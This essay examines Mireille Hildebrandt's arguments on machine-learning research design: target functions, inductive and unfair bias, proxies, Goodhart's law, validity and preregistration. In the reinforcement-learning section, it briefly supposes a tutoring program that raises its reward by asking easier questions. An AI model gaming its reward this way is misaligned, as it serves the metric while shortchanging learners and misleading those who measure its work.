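# Mireille Hildebrandt on the Methodology and Validity of Machine Learning

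## Who Hildebrandt is and how she describes machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs improve at a task by processing data, instead of following rules a programmer has fully written out. Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher of law, has argued in a series of texts since 2017 that people should judge such programs by their research design. She asks who chose the data, the task and the measure of success, and whether those choices still hold once the program is used outside its dataset and begins to affect people.

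Hildebrandt spent most of her career at two universities. She was a research professor in the law faculty of Vrije Universiteit Brussel and held a part-time chair in the science faculty of Radboud University in Nijmegen, where she taught law to computer science students. She retired from Radboud on 1 July 2024, according to the university's *Hildebrandt to be Professor Emerita from July 2024*. FARI's *Keynote speech 1*, a speaker's biography for a Brussels conference, lists her as Professor Emerita at both universities. From 2019 she led "Counting as a Human Being in the Era of Computational Law" (COHUBICOL), a project funded by an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council (ERC). Lawyers and computer scientists worked together on it to study legal technologies, such as software that predicts judgments.

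Mireille Hildebrandt is a lawyer who includes the "methodological integrity" of data-driven systems in her legal research, according to her Radboud University profile, *M. Hildebrandt (Mireille)*. By this she means that a system's data, task and measures fit its purpose, and that others can test them. Someone who wants to contest a risk score has little to go on without knowing what the designers counted as success. Data protection law also requires organisations to specify a purpose before they process personal data, and Hildebrandt noticed that a learning program needs something similar, since it cannot improve until someone defines improvement. She made an early version of this connection in *Learning as a Machine* (Hildebrandt, 2017), a paper on learning analytics, the analysis of data about students. She argued there that collecting less data and opening profiles to inspection would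 improve the method as well as protect the students.

### Task, performance measure and experience

Hildebrandt takes her definition of machine learning from Tom Mitchell, the computer scientist who wrote the 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*. A program learns if its performance at a task T, measured by P, improves with experience E. In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, Hildebrandt (2019) works through Mitchell's example of a program that learns checkers. T is playing checkers, P is the percentage of games won, and E is practice games the program plays against itself.

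The program needs a target function, the mathematical relation between inputs and correct outputs. One candidate takes a board and returns the best legal move, but Mitchell found it easier to aim for a function V that gives every board a number. The program can then choose the legal move that leads to the board with the highest value. In Mitchell's textbook, V is 100 for a won final board, −100 for a lost one and 0 for a draw. Any earlier board takes the value of the final board that best play would reach. This definition is exact, but to compute V the program would have to search every continuation to the end of the game, so it has to use an approximation.

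Hildebrandt skips the algebra, though it shows where the human choices enter. Mitchell approximates V with a weighted sum:

V̂(b) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

Here x₁ to x₆ count each side's pieces, kings and threatened pieces on the board b. Learning means adjusting the seven weights. The hypothesis space is the set of functions the learner can choose from, in this case every possible setting of those weights.

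Supervised learning works from examples that pair an input with the output the learner should give. A game of checkers supplies only a final result, and a lost game may contain excellent early positions before a later blunder. Mitchell's program therefore makes its own pairs, using its current estimate for the next board on which it has to move as the training value for the present one. If it rates the present board at 20 and the next at 30, the error is 10. The program then changes each weight by a small constant times the error times the count which that weight multiplies. With a constant of 0.1 and three black pieces on the board, the weight for black pieces rises by 3.

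Mitchell divides the system into four modules. One plays the games, a second turns their records into training examples, a third fits a general function to the examples, and a fourth picks new starting boards for practice. Hildebrandt regards the third, the generalizer, as the core because it has to cover games that nobody has played yet. The function doesn't have to be a weighted sum of six counts. Another team could count other things or combine them differently, and it would get a program that plays differently.

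Hildebrandt (2018), in *Preregistration of machine learning research design. Against P-hacking*, stresses that this space of candidate functions starts as the developer's informed guess about what patterns the data might contain. A very detailed space lets the learner fit accidents of its training data and then do badly on new cases (overfitting). The learner may miss important connections if the space is coarse.

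Developers usually split the data they have. They fit the weights on a training set, perhaps 80% of the data, and check the result on a validation set. Hildebrandt uses "test set" to mean data that did not exist when the system was trained, whereas practitioners usually mean a further portion of existing data that they hold out until the end. In her scheme, a good score on a practitioner's test set therefore shows only accuracy on historical data. She writes that accuracy on the data does not guarantee accuracy in the world, and a held-out test addresses this concern only if future data are of the same kind.

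### Three meanings of "bias"

Hildebrandt uses the word "bias" in three senses and does not always say when she switches between them. In the 2018 chapter, it means a pattern in data, which is any departure from a random distribution. An algorithm that looks for such patterns will almost always find some, so the task is to separate the relevant ones from the spurious ones.

Inductive bias is the set of assumptions a learner needs in order to generalise from cases it has seen to cases it has not. Suppose that three yes-or-no questions describe every case, which makes eight possible cases, and that a learner has seen the right label for seven of them. Two labelings of all eight fit what it has seen, and they disagree about the eighth. Without a further assumption, the learner has, in Mitchell's words, "no rational basis for classifying any unseen instances". The weighted sum in the checkers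 program is one such assumption, because it treats the value of a position as adding up from separate counts. A pattern, by contrast, can exist in the data whether or not any learner is equipped to find it, though the two senses are easy to confuse because Hildebrandt cites the same chapter of Mitchell's book for both.

The third sense is unfair discrimination. Hildebrandt's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts. Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether the defendants reoffended over the following two years. In *Machine Bias* (2016) they reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 47.7% of white defendants and 28.0%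 of black defendants had received a low score. Hildebrandt misstates this second comparison by placing the white defendants' wrongly low scores among people who did not reoffend, for whom a low score would have been correct.

Hildebrandt's diagnosis holds despite this mistake. The training data recorded more reoffending among black people, and nobody had designed the system to even out the resulting errors. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, whose 2017 article Hildebrandt cites, showed that if a high score is equally reliable for two groups with different recorded reoffending rates, an imperfect score cannot produce both false positives and false negatives at equal rates in the two groups. No repair is neutral, because somebody has to choose which of these equalities to give up.

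Hildebrandt holds that inductive bias is productive and unavoidable, while unfair bias should be found and contested. In her slides for a talk, *Saving ML from Crappy Applications* (2019), she wrote, "The problem is not bias, but what bias & how it was constructed". Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, an analysis from the philosophy of induction, points to designers' epistemic reasons for their inductive assumptions, meaning reasons to do with getting at the truth. Given those reasons, we can't simply conclude that every such assumption is a political choice, but he adds that value judgments still come in when designers put the reasons into practice.

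She also finds a parallel in the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. In *Truth and Method*, Gadamer argued that nobody can begin to understand a text without some prejudice about what it means, and that the Enlightenment made the word pejorative. For him, readers must be willing to question their prejudices. Hildebrandt writes that Gadamer "basically said the same thing" as Mitchell. The comparison is fair in that both think a mind or program needs prior assumptions to learn or understand anything, but it fits less well after that starting point. Gadamer's readers can revise their expectations as they read, including their idea of what the text is about, whereas the checkers program can revise only its seven weights. The people who design the system and those who live with its results therefore have to do the questioning that Gadamer asks of readers, and Hildebrandt wants them to do it.

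### The argument from human anticipation

Hildebrandt's main argument about the limits of machine learning runs through the 2018 and 2019 texts and returns in Hildebrandt (2022), in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, an article on recommender systems. Set out by premises, it goes like this:

1. Every machine-learning exercise assumes an ideal target function that relates inputs to outputs.
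2. A system can train only on past data, so its designers also assume that future data will follow the same distribution.
3. People anticipate how others expect them to act, and they adjust, including to systems that predict them.
4. So an assumption that may hold for checkers fails for human interaction.

The third premise rests on what sociologists call double contingency, in which two people each act on a guess about what the other expects of them. In 2022 Hildebrandt described people who sense, rightly or wrongly, how a system is framing them and shift their behaviour without much calculation, which is different from deliberate cheating. The argument is related to Goodhart's law, that a measure loses its value once people make it a target.

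A hypothetical tax office illustrates the mechanism. Its model learns from past audits that returns with many round numbers are often fraudulent, so the office starts auditing those returns. Once fraudsters hear about this, they stop rounding, while honest people who estimate their expenses continue to round. The model still accurately describes last year's taxpayers, but it now leads the office to audit the wrong people.

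Hildebrandt's phrase "the distribution" covers two things that can change in such a case. The mix of inputs may shift, with fewer round numbers overall, or the relation between input and output may shift, so that round numbers no longer indicate fraud. A model can often still work after the first change, but the argument depends on the second, which ruins the model.

The contrast with games is also incomplete. Checkers and Go players anticipate too, yet programs beat them, so anticipation alone cannot be what defeats a learning program. The difference must lie in how freely people can act on what they anticipate. A Go player who sees a trap still has to place a stone on a free point, whereas a taxpayer can change accountant, move abroad or campaign against the audits. Hildebrandt could give this answer, since she describes the rules of real life as ambiguous and shifting, but the premise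 about anticipation does not support the conclusion without it.

A more serious difficulty with the first premise is that machine learning does not need a true function behind human behaviour, only regularities that last long enough to be useful. If two people with identical records act differently, no function from records to actions exists, but a model can still estimate correctly that three in ten such people will miss a payment. Hildebrandt partly concedes this. She writes that the ideal target function may not really "exist" anyway, and she counts it as good news that designers can test rival approximations. The second premise, about stability, remains, but stability comes in degrees. People cannot respond to a prediction that never affects them, and even when they can respond, they often have no reason to, as with most commuters, who will take the same train tomorrow.

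Her wording on this point varies. In 2018 she wrote that the assumption that mathematical functions govern reality "does not necessarily hold for human society". A year later she called the assumption of a target function "simply wrong" for behaviour outside unambiguous rules, and in 2022 she called the assumption of similar distributions wrong for human behaviour, without qualification. Her argument supports only the earliest version. How far and how fast people's behaviour shifts is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between music listeners and mortgage applicants. The 2022 article gives reasons to expect a shift but does not measure one. It also describes recommender systems that keep steering users back towards their past preferences. Where that happens, the predictions make users' future behaviour more like their past behaviour, which inflates the model's apparent accuracy.

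Hildebrandt also cites David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems as proof that success on one set of data never implies success on new data. In the version for supervised learning, every learner has the same average accuracy on unseen cases, 50%, across all possible yes-or-no problems. The eight-case example shows why. If every possible labeling is equally likely, then for each one in which the eighth label is "yes" there is an otherwise identical one in which it is "no", so any guess is right half the time.

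The no free lunch theorem concerns "all possible problems", and Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that almost all of these are noise. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Of all strings of a given length, at most about one in a thousand can be shortened by eleven bits or more, while real datasets can be shortened by far more. The researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of image and tabular datasets, and could therefore reject the idea that the labels are random. They also rearranged tables about advertising clicks and airline delays into images, fed them to networks designed for pictures, and found that the networks still generalised. Because clicks are human behaviour, the shared structure extends to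 data about social life.

The theorem therefore gives Hildebrandt's argument very little support. David Hume had already pointed out in the eighteenth century that past success does not logically guarantee future success. However, Goldblum and colleagues expressly exclude the case in which a model is applied to data from a different distribution than the one it was trained on. Hildebrandt's argument from anticipation is about that case, so their results do not refute it.

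### Closed games and the AI of late 2026

In 2018 Hildebrandt wrote that brute computing power could master Go because its rules are fixed and closed, while complex social phenomena remained "elusive" however much data a system had. AI has since succeeded at much more than board games. On the launch page *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that its model, one of the strongest, helped to solve long-open problems in mathematics and then scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. OpenAI also reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system explores and solves unfamiliar environments. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

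Mathematics still counts as closed under her distinction in one respect, because a proof is either valid or it isn't. But in 2019 she also attributed the success in games to their "limited set of options", and the next step in a proof isn't limited in that way. A reliable way to check the result seems to matter more than a small number of possible moves.

The software and office work challenges her argument more. Those requests come in ordinary, ambiguous language, and the models learned to handle them largely from human writing, which follows no unambiguous rules. OpenAI reports that the same model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. That is well short of perfect, but it would be surprising if learning required a rule-bound domain. The inference that models can't learn reliably without fixed rules was too strong in 2019, and it is much harder to defend now.

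The scores are uneven, though, with the model close to the maximum on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 and much further below it on computer use. All three tests also had their tasks and scoring fixed in advance. Hildebrandt suspects that a good score in a well-defined setting may not carry over to a looser one, and no benchmark result, however high, can settle whether she is right.

Neither the successes nor the failures test her argument about anticipation, because a theorem stays true whatever a model predicts about it, and an online form doesn't change its questions when a model fills it in. To test that argument, researchers would have to take a system that scores people and compare its accuracy before and after those people begin to respond to it.

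## Deciding what counts before counting: qualification and proxies

Before researchers can measure how accurate a scoring system is, someone has to decide what the score stands for. Hildebrandt takes this point from the sociologists Michel Callon and John Law, who wrote in 2005 about "qualculation", a word that joins quality to calculation. Quantification (counting, measuring or calculating) depends on prior qualification, which means deciding what kind of thing something is.

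Her example is a researcher who wants to count the cups in a building. To use invented numbers, the building might contain 40 ceramic mugs used for coffee, 25 paper cups, 12 small espresso glasses, 8 ceramic cups used for both soup and coffee, and 5 ceramic cups used only for soup.

| What counts as a cup | Total |
|---|---|
| Any ceramic cup | 53 |
| Any ceramic cup that people use for coffee | 48 |
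| Anything people drink coffee from | 85 |
| Any of these items that needs washing | 65 |

All four totals are correct, but someone buying a dishwasher needs the 65, not the 85. Although counting depends on a definition, it isn't arbitrary, because some definitions are wrong for a given purpose.

Hildebrandt also distinguishes the wording of a definition (its connotation) from the things people apply it to (its denotation). Suppose the researcher defines a cup as "anything people drink coffee from" and sends assistants round the building to count. If they skip the espresso glasses because glasses don't look like cups, they will report 73 instead of 85. Nobody who sees only the 73 could spot the mistake, because the assistants added correctly.

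Cups are an easy case. Hildebrandt's harder example is counting how many people like long hair. Someone has to decide how long is long and whether dogs count, which is manageable. "Liking" is harder to define, because people understand it through tacit knowledge that they can't fully spell out. Some concepts are also "essentially contested", the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for concepts whose meaning people disagree about at a basic level. A developer who counts clicks on a thumbs-up icon has chosen one interpretation of liking, and Hildebrandt calls such a click "a very remote proxy" for it.

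Fraud and credit risk raise the same difficulty with more at stake. A tax office could count as fraudulent every return that an auditor corrected, which would include honest mistakes, or only those that led to a conviction, which would exclude every case it settled. A bank predicting who will be unable to repay a loan might count anyone who falls 90 days behind within two years. That would include a borrower who withholds payment in a dispute and miss one who keeps up by borrowing from relatives. The bank also has no repayment outcomes for the applicants it turned down.

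Hildebrandt thinks developers mostly choose such proxies because they need data that are available, easy to calculate with and preferably cheap. Meeting these practical needs is no reason to think that a proxy fits.

### Where proxies enter a system

A recommender system selects films, products or news items for its users, and Hildebrandt finds proxies in it from the start. Its purpose may be to give people what they like, need or want, which are three different things. The developer has to turn this purpose into a task a computer can perform, such as predicting which items a person will click. The features, which are the inputs the system uses to make predictions, are also proxies. If they include the clicks of "similar" users, someone has had to define similarity.

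In supervised learning, a researcher often chooses the labels and writes instructions for students or paid workers, who then apply the labels to the data. These workers may know much less about the subject than the researcher, or they may be tired. Developers treat the labelled data as the ground truth and use it to train and score the system, so a system can score very well even when the labels are wrong or irrelevant.

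Even experts disagree with one another (inter-rater disagreement) and sometimes with their own earlier judgments (intra-rater disagreement). Suppose three radiologists each read 100 X-rays for signs of a disease. They agree on 80 and split two to one on the other 20. The developers want one label per image, so they use the majority vote, which removes the disagreement from the data. A model that reproduces every label then scores 100%, but it agrees with the average radiologist on about 93 images, because it matches two of the three on each split image.

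Hildebrandt objects that the disagreement itself may be important. The 20 split images might show an early stage of the disease, or a condition that neither label covers, and a doctor would want to know this before choosing a treatment. Developers can instead keep the votes and train the model to give a two-to-one image a value of two-thirds. This preserves the fact that the radiologists disagreed, but not their reasons.

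Unsupervised learning uses no labels, but people still choose the data, the mathematical technique and the goal, so Hildebrandt denies that the program finds the categories by itself. In an invented example that supports her, a shop describes its customers by monthly visits and monthly spending. Ann comes twice and spends €100, Bo comes ten times and spends €110, and Cy comes three times and spends €160. A program that groups customers by the straight-line distance between these pairs of numbers puts Ann with Bo, who is about 13 units away, while Cy is 60 away. If the developer enters the same spending in hundreds of euros, Ann is 8 units from Bo but only about 1.2 from Cy, so the program puts Ann with Cy instead.

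In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts to a numerical reward, which is a proxy for the real goal. In checkers the proxy is nearly perfect, since winning is the point of the game. A reward for every correct answer works less well for a tutoring program, because the program could raise its total by asking easier questions. Hildebrandt similarly says that developers of language models may use all the text on the internet as a proxy for the world, provided they remember that it is a proxy. What these models can now do suggests that the text is a rich proxy, but it leaves out whatever nobody has written down.

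### *Learning as a Machine* and the inversion

Hildebrandt's interest in this problem goes back at least to *Learning as a Machine*, an article that began as a keynote at LAK '16, a learning analytics conference held in Edinburgh in April 2016. Learning analytics typically relies on records such as log-ins and quiz answers. Hildebrandt examined what the field assumes about learning, particularly what it takes from behaviourism, the school of psychology that explains observable behaviour without referring to the mind.

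Hildebrandt drew on three thinkers for her account of "learning as a machine". Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist, trained dogs to salivate at a signal that regularly came before food. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described learning as a change in a system that lets it do the same kind of task better the next time. The psychologist James Gibson, who was not a behaviourist, studied perception as a relation between an animal and its surroundings. He coined the word "affordance" for what the surroundings offer the animal, as a chair offers a person a seat. Hildebrandt later adapted the concept to describe what a designed environment allows particular people to do, given their capabilities.

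Hildebrandt then examines how data-driven education affects students' privacy, non-discrimination and the presumption of innocence, through both the processing of personal data and profiling by machine learning. She proposes two remedies, data minimisation (collecting no more personal data than the purpose requires) and profile transparency. She expects them to protect the "creativity, humour, and contestability of human learning" as well as improve the method.

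Collecting less data may improve a method, although statisticians usually want more. One possible reason is that a university that has to justify recording log-in times must first say what it thinks they are evidence of, which other people can then dispute. Transparency helps in a similar way, because a student the system has classed as disengaged can explain that she downloads the readings and studies offline.

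Saari (2019) argues in *Out of the Box* that behaviourist principles, though often called obsolete, have been central to the development of instructional technology. Knox, Williamson and Bayne expect a "machine behaviourism" in education, in which behaviourist theory and machine learning together steer students towards aims set by others.

In 2022 Hildebrandt made her criticism more precise. Normally a researcher starts with a concept, such as appetite, and picks something observable, such as saliva, as a rough sign of it. In her account, behaviourists often reverse this, treating the saliva as what is real and "appetite" as a loose name for it. In the same way, ticking a box on a screen becomes what consent is. Nobody can then ask whether the tick was a good sign of consent, because "consent" no longer means anything beyond the tick.

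Hildebrandt is right that the inversion is a mistake, but her history of the idea is less convincing. She places behavioural economics in the behaviourist line, yet Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who did most to found it, explained people's choices by mental processes, which strict behaviourists refused to do. The older economic theory of revealed preference, which infers preferences from what people choose, would have been a better example.

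### Are clicks just clicks?

Hildebrandt argues that turning human action into data changes it into something else. She is responding to the fact that developers could object that clicks and purchases are real events and so are not proxies for anything. Someone may open an article out of interest, by accident, or to see how bad it is, and the log entry is the same in all three cases. She draws on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who insists that computer data differ from the objects and actions they represent.

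The Canadian education technologist Stephen Downes has defended behaviourist method on another ground, that there is nothing else to work with. Downes (2014) was commenting on a post about behaviourism in educational technology, almost two years before Hildebrandt's keynote. He argued that the mind remains a black box, and that technologists measure responses because technology cannot respond to "intentions" or mental "constructions" it cannot detect. He added that nobody was happy with this, and expected it to last until scientists could map the brain accurately.

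Hildebrandt replies to this kind of argument by accepting that we have access only to what we can observe, but rejecting the claim that only what we can observe exists or matters. Downes needs only the first claim to defend the method. He comes close to the second, stronger claim when he calls intentions "made-up", but his argument about measurement doesn't support that.

Doozandeh (2022) poses a more awkward challenge for Hildebrandt. In *Cognitive Crisis of Psychology*, he argues that psychologists borrow mental concepts from everyday language and misuse their ambiguity when they design experiments. One consequence, Doozandeh says, is the replication crisis, the failure of many published findings to hold up when others repeat the study. On this view, the richness of a word like "liking" causes the trouble, and researchers would do better to drop the word and study the clicks.

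A company could follow this advice by claiming only that its system predicts clicks, and Hildebrandt would then have little to object to in its choice of label. But the company could no longer tell users that it finds what they like, or tell advertisers that it knows what people want. Those claims are about preferences, so the company would need some reason to think that clicks are good evidence of what people prefer.

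*Ambient Intelligence and Problems with Inferring Desires from Behaviour* makes a related argument about technology that observes people's natural behaviour and tries to serve their desires. It traces many of the ethical problems of such technology to a behaviourist view of desire. A standard difficulty with that view is that behaviour reveals a desire only in combination with beliefs. For example, carrying an umbrella is a sign of wanting to stay dry only in someone who expects rain.

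### When the proxy becomes the target

Even a good proxy can become unreliable once people act on it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a news site shows two articles to 100 readers each. The better article gets 60 clicks, and 45 readers say afterwards that they liked it. The weaker one gets 20 clicks, and 10 readers say they liked it. Clicks are a decent proxy at this stage because they rank the better article first.

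The site then starts to rank articles by clicks. The publisher of the weaker article gives it a teasing headline, and it now gets 80 clicks from 100 readers, though still only 10 of them like it. The site therefore promotes the worse article. Some readers feel cheated and begin to avoid teasing headlines, including those above articles they would have enjoyed, so the meaning of a missing click changes too.

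This is Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart first stated in 1975 about statistical regularities that people use for control. The familiar version about measures and targets comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about quality indicators in universities. Hildebrandt explains how this can happen in universities without anyone intending to deceive. Researchers whose careers depend on publication counts publish the same content in several journals with slight changes. New journals start up to publish the extra articles, nobody can read them all, and managers rely even more on citation counts.

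When Hildebrandt applies Goodhart's law to recommender systems, the measure is the distribution of users' past behaviour, and the target is future behaviour that resembles it. This stretches Strathern's idea a little, because academics know which numbers count and have strong reasons to raise them, while ordinary users seldom know how a system measures them and gain nothing from a higher click count. Hildebrandt says that users sense it anyway and adapt, which is plausible for some of them. The case for Goodhart's law is stronger for the publishers and sellers who supply a platform, since they have the same knowledge and incentives as academics.

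Hildebrandt also warns that trying to fix the problem with better metrics may make it worse, and that a system which tries to create, predict and target preferences at once will not work in the long run. This is too sweeping. If the news site asked a random sample of readers what they thought of an article and ranked by their answers, a teasing headline would benefit its publisher much less. Publishers might eventually find ways to influence the survey too, but a measure that works for three years instead of three weeks is still an improvement. Developers can also retrain a system as behaviour changes, though it will always lag somewhat.

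### Does micro-targeting work?

Micro-targeting uses data about individuals to choose messages for them. Hildebrandt suspects that the industry's main success has been persuading advertisers to pay for it. She points out that the *New York Times* stopped behavioural advertising in Europe when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation came into force, and reported that its advertising revenue rose. Procter & Gamble sharply cut its digital advertising budget and reported a 10% increase in outreach a year later. She also cites research that found limited gains for publishers.

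This is weak evidence for so broad a doubt. Both companies' reports compare one period with another, and much else may have changed in between. Outreach is also a proxy, since it counts the people who see an advertisement, not those it persuades. And even if publishers gain little from targeting, advertisers or intermediaries may gain a lot. A post on downes.ca assumes the opposite view, saying the history of advertising has made it clear that people can implant ideas in others, but it offers no experiment either.

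Hildebrandt writes that anyone who asks for data to prove her point "entirely misunderstands the point". That is a fair answer for the conceptual claim that data differ from what they represent, but not for the claim that targeting fails, which is a prediction about what people will do.

Two experiments from 2025 bear on that prediction. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either a person or GPT-4, which is now several generations old. When the model had basic personal details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4% of the debates in which one side did better. When it lacked those details, they found no reliable difference between the model and people.

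Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a far larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Personalising the messages made much less difference.

So personalised persuasion can work, at least in conversation, and Hildebrandt's wording understates this. But the larger study supports her suspicion that personal data add less than their sellers suggest. Neither experiment used click histories or measured purchases, so commercial micro-targeting could work better or worse than these results imply.

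### Testing whether a proxy fits

Since at least the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether measures capture the concepts they are meant to capture, a property they call construct validity. A construct is a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. Researchers check whether a measure covers all parts of the construct, whether it correlates with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity), and whether it correlates only weakly with measures of different things (discriminant validity).

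The news site could test its clicks this way by comparing them with readers' ratings or with how many readers finish the article. It could also show the same article under two headlines to randomly chosen groups. If one headline gets 20 clicks and the other gets 80, but 10 readers in each group like the article, clicks mainly measure the headline. Researchers can test language model benchmarks in the same way. If a model does well on a set of law questions but much worse once someone changes the names and details, its first score partly measured familiarity with the original questions.

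Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues made such a comparison in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). American health systems were using a program to pick patients for extra care, and its developers had used future medical costs as a proxy for medical need. The researchers compared its scores with patients' actual illnesses. At the same score, black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, because the health system spent less on black patients with the same needs. Correcting this disparity would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program predicted costs about as well for both groups, so testing only the accuracy of those predictions would not have revealed the problem.

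Hildebrandt's argument gives a reason to look for a failure like this one, but no way to find out how large it is or whom it affects. Construct validation provides a procedure for doing so. It also makes her position less absolute, since every proxy differs from what it stands for but only some differ enough to matter. Her use of Goodhart's law shows why validators should repeat their tests, because a proxy that passed before a company began ranking people by it may fail a year later.

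Validation can require more data, which is in tension with her case for collecting less. Obermeyer and colleagues could not have found the disparity without records of patients' race and illnesses, and a university that wants to know whether it misjudges students with jobs by their log-in times has to find out which students have jobs. Data minimisation can allow this only if the purpose that justifies collecting data includes testing the system as well as running it.

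## Accuracy on data and validity in the world

A system can mislead people even when its labels are right. In her 2018 chapter, Hildebrandt argues that accuracy on a dataset is not the same as correctness in the world. Her example is a model that predicted patients' deaths well but could have led hospitals to send some very vulnerable patients home. Its labels recorded whether a patient had died, which needs little interpretation.

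She also makes the stronger claim that we can't be sure a system gets things right unless we can explain why it does. She is arguing against the popular idea that accuracy and interpretability trade off, and that anyone who wants the best results must therefore accept a system nobody understands.

A system can score well by using a pattern that holds only in its dataset. People can ask whether the pattern makes sense if they can see it, but with an opaque system they see only the high score. This reasoning supports Hildebrandt's claim about accuracy. The stronger claim also needs the premise that nobody can discover such an error without explaining how the system works.

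### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) and reanalyse one of its datasets. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (just under 11%) died. It has 46 features for each patient, from age and blood pressure to X-ray findings. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

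One of the original project's programs learned explicit rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without that care.

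Testing on held-out patients could not reveal the mistake, because those patients had received the same care as the ones in the training data. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die in intensive care and 20% would die if sent home. The model learns the 5% figure, and the test data confirm it. The hospital needs the 20% figure, which isn't in the records because nobody sent those patients home.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They knew ways to correct the asthma problem, such as removing that feature, but couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If doctors also treated pregnant women aggressively, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team instead used readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers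 could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

Caruana and colleagues' model gives each feature a separate curve that raises or lowers a patient's risk, and adds a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, was 0.858. Logistic regression scored 0.843, and random forests, which are much harder to read, scored 0.846. The old neural networks had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these data, so the readable model roughly matched them. This supports Hildebrandt's view that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is not inevitable, at least for data in tables of meaningful features.

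Her retelling differs from the paper in two details. She lists heart disease among the conditions that seemed to lower risk, where Caruana and colleagues discuss chronic lung disease. She also says that extra care explains all the patterns, but the researchers say this firmly only about asthma. They suspect the same explanation for lung disease and chest pain and call for further investigation.

### Predicting judgments that courts have already made

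Many researchers say that their programs predict court decisions. Most train and test them on the facts section of published judgments, which a lawyer advising a client before the hearing doesn't have. Judges write that section after hearing the evidence and settling disputes about what happened, and they leave out whatever doesn't matter to the outcome.

This is a form of data leakage, in which a model receives information during testing that its users would not have. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), report that an earlier study had even left in arguments that referred to the outcome. For cases from the European Court of Human Rights, they compared the facts in the final judgments with summaries the court had published, often years earlier, when it notified the government of a complaint. They scored models by F1, which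 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. The best model scored 0.92 on the final judgments and 0.64 on the earlier summaries.

Leakage may not explain the whole gap. The summaries give only the applicant's account, while the judgments also cover the state's side, so using the summaries also removed some legitimate information. Still, 0.64 is the relevant figure for forecasting.

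In *Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023), Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers and found only 12 that used suitable data for predicting decisions. McBride worked on Hildebrandt's COHUBICOL project. Some papers report accuracies of 98% or 99%, but the few that use suitable text rarely pass 70%. In *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2022), Medvedeva and two colleagues propose separate names for the tasks called prediction. "Outcome identification" is finding a verdict in a text that refers to it, "categorisation" is sorting judgments by outcome after removing such references, and "forecasting" is predicting a decision from documents that predate it.

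The researchers found this problem by asking when the court had written each text, without having to explain a model. This example therefore supports Hildebrandt's attention to research design but counts against the extra premise her stronger claim needs.

### P-hacking

In ordinary p-hacking, researchers try different analyses until one gives a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a result statistically significant. Hildebrandt's version has a capital P, for the performance measure. She imagines a system that scores 67% on one measure and 98% on another, whose developers are tempted to report only the 98%. She doesn't say which measures she has in mind, but an invented screening program for 1,000 people produces both numbers:

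| | Program raises alarm | Program raises no alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Healthy | 10 | 960 | 970 |

The program classifies 980 of the 1,000 people correctly, so its accuracy is 98%. It finds 20 of the 30 who are ill, so its sensitivity is 67%. A program that classified everyone as healthy would have an accuracy of 97% but a sensitivity of 0%.

The results also depend on how common the illness is among the people tested. In *EU Data Protection Law*, her slides for a computing conference, Hildebrandt (2019) notes that if 95% of people with breast cancer get a certain test result, it doesn't follow that 95% of people with that result have cancer. Suppose a clinic uses the screening program where only 3 in 1,000 people are ill. With the same error rates, it finds 2 of the 3 and raises about 10 false alarms for every 1,000 people screened. Its accuracy rises to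 almost 99%, but the share of alarms that are correct falls from two-thirds to one-sixth.

Developers can also get a better number by changing the task. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, give an example from research on how social media posts spread. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be right almost 100% of the time, because very few posts do. A model that predicts the number of reposts accounts for only about 35% of the variation. Both figures are true, but a reader who sees only the first may think the problem is nearly solved.

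### Hildebrandt's remedies

Hildebrandt proposes that anyone who puts a machine-learning application on the market should preregister its research design, including later updates. Preregistration means filing a dated plan before seeing the results. She suggests that the EU could require it by updating its Machinery Directive.

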